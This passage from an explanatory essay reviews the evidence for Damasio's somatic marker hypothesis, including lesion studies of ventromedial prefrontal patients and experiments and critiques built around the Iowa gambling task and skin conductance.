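Twelve out of twelve is impressive, but the result's significance depends on how the patients were selected. Doctors sent Elliot to Damasio because his life had fallen apart. Damasio does not explain how he found the others, but the title of the 1990 paper shows that the patients in the picture experiment had both frontal damage and "sociopathic behavior". The Iowa group used the term "acquired sociopathy" for people who met the psychiatric criteria for sociopathic disorder after a brain injury. A study of such people cannot show how many others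 have the same damage but manage their lives well. It also cannot show whether those others still respond to disturbing pictures, which would be the most informative comparison.

Even if every patient had both defects, one lesion could have caused them separately. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews such patients and concludes that the region is critical for various aspects of cognition, emotion and behaviour. Damasio considered that Elliot might have a subtle defect of working memory, though he thought the lack of emotion might be causing that too. Rolls has proposed that patients such as EVR fail to change their behaviour when rewards and punishments change. Elliot persisted with failing ventures, which fits this proposal, but he had no trouble switching rules in the card-sorting test.

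Damasio also discusses an older group of patients who were not selected for making bad decisions. From the 1930s, surgeons treated severe anxiety and agitation with prefrontal leucotomy, which cuts white matter in the frontal lobes. Afterwards the patients were calm, but their emotions seemed flat and they appeared less creative and decisive than before. However, they had been mentally ill before surgery, and Damasio acknowledges that the early evidence is far from ideal.

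Later researchers have studied patients chosen for their tumour or for the location of their damage. For *The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions* (2016), Abel, Manzel and colleagues examined the records of 70 people who had had meningiomas removed. The patients as a whole coped less well with everyday life after surgery, and those with ventromedial damage declined most. The ventromedial group also had specific problems with decisions that depend on weighing rewards and losses, but did not differ from the other patients in intellect, memory, language or perception. This is much better evidence than Elliot's case that ventromedial damage can impair decisions while sparing intelligence, because the researchers did not select patients for their failures in everyday life.

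It does not connect the bad decisions to a loss of feeling. *Acquired Personality Disturbances After Meningioma Resection* (2020) comes closer. Among 38 patients, 18 of them with ventromedial lesions, personality changes after surgery were strongly associated with a poorer quality of life, assessed by how well patients functioned day to day. But a change in personality can involve much more than reduced emotion, and the association does not show which problem came first.

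The most recent of these studies complicates the view that these patients do not care. Scheffer and colleagues recruited 13 people with ventromedial lesions, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Forty times, each participant chose whether to focus on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph or just describe the child's appearance. The ventromedial group chose the feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% and 37% in the other two groups, although the researchers had expected them to avoid the feelings. A second version of the task also showed no meaningful difference. The patients may still be willing to think about someone's feelings without being moved by them, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such patients had weaker bodily responses to images of people in pain. Seven of the 13 ventromedial patients also had damage on only one side of the brain, while Damasio's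 claims concern damage on both.

Ventromedial damage may even improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) examined 16 people with damage to the inner frontal lobe on one side and a man, MJ, with rare ventromedial damage on both sides. It found that ventromedial damage can make choices less biased. This fits Damasio's view that a missing marker helped his patient on the icy road, but makes it less plausible that the damage impairs decision-making in general.

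### Damage outside the frontal lobes

Damasio's best argument for a causal link is that the two defects also occur together after damage to other parts of the emotional system. Some right-hemisphere strokes leave people paralysed on the left side and unaware of it, a condition called anosognosia. Their damage includes the right somatosensory cortices, which Damasio thinks hold the brain's most complete map of the body. They hear terrible news about their health without sadness or anger, and they plan badly for the future. Patients with matching damage in the left hemisphere react to such news normally. The Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas had a stroke of this kind in 1975. He dismissed his paralysis as a myth, invited reporters to go hiking with him, and refused to resign although he could no longer do the job.

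Unlike most rival theories, the somatic marker hypothesis predicts that damage to the brain's map of the body should impair decisions. But a person who does not know he is paralysed will make bad plans whether or not he can feel emotion. Damasio's evidence on the amygdala comes from one woman with damage on both sides, who had normal intelligence, inappropriate emotions and a lifelong history of personal and social problems. He warns against giving her case much weight until researchers have studied others like her. His team needed to record patients' bodily responses as they made decisions to link the missing signal more directly to the bad choice.

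## The card game: experiments on choice and bodily signals

Antoine Bechara, a postdoctoral researcher in Damasio's laboratory, designed the Iowa gambling task, a card game that could reproduce the patients' bad decisions under controlled conditions. Researchers can record a player's skin conductance before each choice to look for a somatic marker at the moment it is supposed to act.

### Four decks of cards

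The player sits in front of four decks and receives a loan of $2,000 in play money. The player tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any deck. Every card pays out, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card. The experimenter stops the game after 100 cards but does not tell the player beforehand how long it will last.

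| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from a bad deck earn $1,000 and cost $1,250, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from a good deck earn $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 a card. Bechara's team asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they could not work out each deck's net result. The team concluded that players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are risky.

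In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy people tried all the decks, returned to A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients started the same way but kept going back to A and B. Damasio writes that they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, although several of them had poor memories. The team tested Elliot three more times over the following months, and he did not improve, whereas healthy people did.

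Elliot wanted to win and described himself as cautious. By the end of the game he could tell which decks were bad, yet he had kept choosing them. The task captured the gap between knowledge and choice that the hypothesis is meant to explain. But the team had again selected patients known to make bad decisions.

### The reversed game

Bechara's team considered three explanations for the patients' losses. The patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, indifferent to penalties, or unable to take future outcomes of either kind into account. To decide between these, Bechara reversed the game, so that every card cost money and only some cards paid a reward. The good decks now cost more per card, but their occasional rewards more than made up for it.

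The team's accounts of the reversed game conflict. In the book, Damasio writes that Elliot and the other patients played it much as healthy people did. The 1994 paper mentions unpublished results in which immediate penalties influenced the patients more than later rewards. Damasio wrote in 1996 that they behaved the same way as in the original game. Bechara, Tranel and Damasio published the full study in 2000 as *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*. It confirmed the 1996 account, since the patients chose the bad decks in both versions.

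Damasio cited the patients' supposedly normal play in the reversed game as evidence that they were not simply indifferent to penalties. Normal play would have been poor evidence of this, because people who ignored penalties would choose the decks with the largest rewards, which are the good decks in that game. People who were unusually attracted to rewards would choose the same decks. Under either explanation the patients should have done well, so their failure counts against both.

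Bechara and colleagues also tried to make the bad decks less tempting by raising the penalties in the original game and lowering the rewards in the reversed one. The patients still chose them. The team describes the defect as "myopia for the future".

The psychologists Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, object that the game has no delayed penalties. A card's win and its penalty come as soon as the player turns it over, so someone who cared only about the next card would still do best with the good decks. The description makes more sense if the patients fail to carry past losses forward. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a few cards, as healthy people did, but soon went back. Dunn and colleagues cite a mathematical model of the patients' choices in which the latest outcome counts for much more than earlier ones.

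### Sweating before a bad choice

In 1996 the Iowa team reported the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Players had to wait between cards, usually more than 15 seconds, so the signal could settle. Both groups responded after wins and losses. As the game went on, the healthy people, but not the patients, also began to respond in the few seconds before they took a card. These anticipatory responses grew with experience and were larger before a card from a bad deck.

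This result fits the hypothesis well, since the patients reacted to an actual loss but not to the prospect of one. Damasio recognised two possible readings. The bodily response might steer players away from the bad decks, or players might first work out which decks are bad and sweat because they know. He preferred the first reading, partly because of his views on evolution and partly because new results from his laboratory suggested that the responses came before players had any knowledge of the decks.

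The team published those results in *Science* as *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients played while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. The researchers stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it.

On average, the healthy players entered a "pre-hunch" period at about card 10, during which they said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, all of them suspected that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could but still chose well, according to a passage from the team's paper quoted in The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997). Three of the six patients also worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. None of the six developed anticipatory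 responses.

The team concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. The second conclusion has better support than the first, because the first depends on what happened in the pre-hunch period. Maia and McClelland point out that the healthy players' preference for the good decks in that period was not statistically significant. In a follow-up article (2005), they add that skin responses did not differ significantly before the hunch period either. Once the players suspected that A and B were risky, the suspicion itself could have made them sweat.

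### How much do players know?

Maia and McClelland suspected that the questions in the 1997 study were too vague to reveal everything the players knew. People may keep quiet about an idea they are unsure of, or give a short answer to get on with the game. In their experiment, 20 students answered the original questions and another 20 answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The second group rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to stick with one deck. They also estimated its usual win, how many cards in ten would bring a loss, and the size of the average loss.

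The researchers used these last three answers to calculate what each student should expect from a deck. For deck B, the correct answers are a win of $100, one loss in ten cards and an average loss of $1,250, which gives an expected result of $100 − (1/10 × $1,250) = −$25 a card. The researchers also judged each choice by what the student had experienced so far, because the bad decks pay better early in the game.

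From the first questions at card 20 onward, most students knew which decks had been better for them. Almost everyone who chose well could give estimates that justified the choice. One apparent exception was playing at random for most of the game, and another could explain her preference in words although her numbers were wrong. The students showed knowledge of the better decks more reliably than they chose them. A second group, who answered the original questions, reproduced the significant results of 1997 and played about as well as the first. The detailed questions therefore seem to have revealed knowledge that the vague ones missed, without teaching the students much about the game.

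Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the theory does not require players to be unaware of which decks are bad. Its central claim is that an emotional signal helps people decide, whether or not they are conscious of the signal or of the facts. They noted that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and recorded no skin responses. They also asked why patients who know which decks are bad do not produce anticipatory responses, if such knowledge causes those responses.

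Maia and McClelland had suggested an answer to this last question in their original article. The damage might disconnect conscious knowledge both from behaviour and from the mechanisms that produce bodily reactions. The patients would then choose badly and fail to sweat, even if sweating did not influence anyone's choices. This explains the patients' results as well as the somatic marker hypothesis does, and the 1997 experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

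Dunn and colleagues regard the Iowa team's reply as a retreat from its earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. That is fair if the reply is compared with the 1997 study, but Damasio had allowed for both conscious and unconscious markers in his book. Maia and McClelland show that healthy people's play can be explained without unconscious influences, though they do not claim to have ruled them out.

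### Unlearning an early preference

The order of the cards suggests another explanation for the patients' losses. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. A player who has learned to like the deck must then unlearn that preference, which psychologists call reversal learning. In earlier experiments, patients with ventromedial damage could learn which of two choices was rewarded but had trouble when the rewards switched.

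Fellows and Farah (2005) tested this explanation by shuffling the cards within the decks. The wins and penalties were the same as in the original game, but the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Maia and McClelland report that the patients played this version about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the signals that mark a deck as good or bad, they should have done badly in this version too.

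Bechara and colleagues answer that reversal learning itself needs an emotional "stop" signal, which they consider a somatic marker. They also doubt that all the patients have trouble with reversal. Many do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule changes without warning. In the gambling task, the patients do leave a bad deck after a penalty, though they soon return.

Maia and McClelland reply that the sorting test requires a different kind of change, in which the person shifts attention from one feature of the cards to another, such as from colour to shape. This shift depends on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex. For simple reversals, they favour the direct route to the striatum that Rolls describes. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive signals from the ventromedial cortex also impairs reversal learning, as one would expect if the signal did not have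 to pass through the body.

They accept that the shuffled game doesn't rule out somatic markers helping people unlearn a preference, but this role would be much smaller than the one Damasio proposed. Reversal learning may also explain some of the patients' troubles outside the laboratory, because those who did worse on reversal tests also tended to function worse in daily life.

Poor play is not specific to ventromedial damage either. Fellows and Farah, and another team, found that people with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also do badly at the gambling task. The Iowa researchers agree, and attribute these patients' losses to poor working memory and other cognitive defects. In an experiment that Dunn and colleagues describe, healthy volunteers also played worse, and were slower to develop anticipatory skin responses, when they had to hold a string of digits in mind during a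 harder version of the game. A low score alone therefore does not show that a person lacks somatic markers.

### Playing with less feedback from the body

A more direct test is to see how people play when their brains receive fewer signals from their bodies. Dunn and colleagues review several such tests. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people whose spinal cords had been severed in the neck, at the sixth vertebra, played as well as healthy people. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control organs and sweat glands. The patients lacked the bodily reactions these nerves normally produce, but they chose the good decks significantly more often than the comparison group did. A study this small could miss a deficit, but its size does not easily explain why the patients did better.

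Other results give the hypothesis a little support. The Iowa team found that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces nerve signals to the brain, were mildly impaired at the game. By 2006 the team had published this finding only in conference abstracts. Another team tested epilepsy patients who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major pathway from the internal organs to the brain. The patients improved during the game when the stimulation was on and got worse when it was off, but their overall scores did not differ.

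Defenders of the hypothesis explain the good results of people with reduced bodily feedback in two main ways. The first is that some signals still reach the brain. A spinal injury does not stop hormones or block the nerves of the face, and patients with autonomic failure still receive signals from their muscles. The second is that the brain could use the as-if loop, which bypasses the body, and people who have lived with an injury for years may have learned to depend on it.

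These explanations are reasonable, and Damasio had described the as-if loop years before, so he did not invent it to escape the results. But as Dunn and colleagues observe, no experiment could realistically block both the as-if loop and every signal from the body. If good play is taken as evidence that the loop is working, and bad play as evidence that markers are missing, no result from the game can count against the hypothesis.

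The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified when people use each loop. In 2004, Bechara proposed that the body loop operates when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. The gambling task is uncertain by design, so by his rule people with reduced bodily feedback should play badly, at least early on. The spinal and autonomic results count against that prediction, unless the remaining bodily signals are enough. The as-if loop may also have been affected in autonomic failure. Brain scans of 15 people with the disease showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help represent the state of the body.

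Dunn and colleagues suggest scanning the brains of people with spinal injuries as they play the game, to see whether good play coincides with activity in the regions that make up the as-if loop. They also suggest testing people soon after an injury, before they have had time to adapt. A deficit that faded over time would support the defenders' explanation.

### What the skin responses mean

The basic findings are fairly reliable. Dunn and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2005 and found that other laboratories had usually reproduced the Iowa team's behavioural results. Fewer laboratories had recorded skin conductance, but those that did had generally found larger responses before choices from the bad decks.

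It is less clear that people need these responses to play well. Crone and colleagues gave a modified version of the game to 96 students and divided them into three groups by score. Only the best players had larger skin responses before bad choices. The middle group learned the game without them, though they may have used bodily signals that the researchers did not measure. About 20% of healthy adults choose mostly from the bad decks, and some of them have normal anticipatory responses. The Iowa team called these people risk-takers who override their markers, but only after seeing the results.

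The responses may also reflect how much money is at stake, because the bad decks have both the largest wins and the largest penalties. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger sums. Players still preferred the good decks, but their skin responses were now larger before good choices. The Iowa team replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. The theory allows this, but Maia and McClelland point out that players would then need another bodily signal to distinguish "good" responses from "bad" ones, and the Iowa team had not identified one.

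Skin conductance also changes slowly, so a response that appears before the card turns may begin after the player has decided. In a simplified version of the game with rhesus monkeys, the responses came after the decision, as the animals waited for a reward. The difference in average response between decks may also come partly from the novelty of the situation, because healthy people take few cards from the bad decks, mostly early in the game. To rule this out, Dunn and colleagues recommend a version in which players sample every deck equally often throughout the game. They also recommend using other bodily measures, such as heart rate and facial muscle activity, alongside skin conductance.

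Naccache and colleagues (2005) studied a man known as RMB, who had damage to the inner part of his left frontal lobe. He also played the gambling task badly, but he responded normally to emotional pictures, both in his body and in what he said he felt. His case suggests that bad choices can have a cause other than abnormal emotional reactions. However, it does not clearly contradict Damasio's hypothesis, because RMB's damage was on one side and differed from that of Damasio's typical patients, and a normal reaction to a picture does not guarantee a normal reaction to the prospect of a loss.
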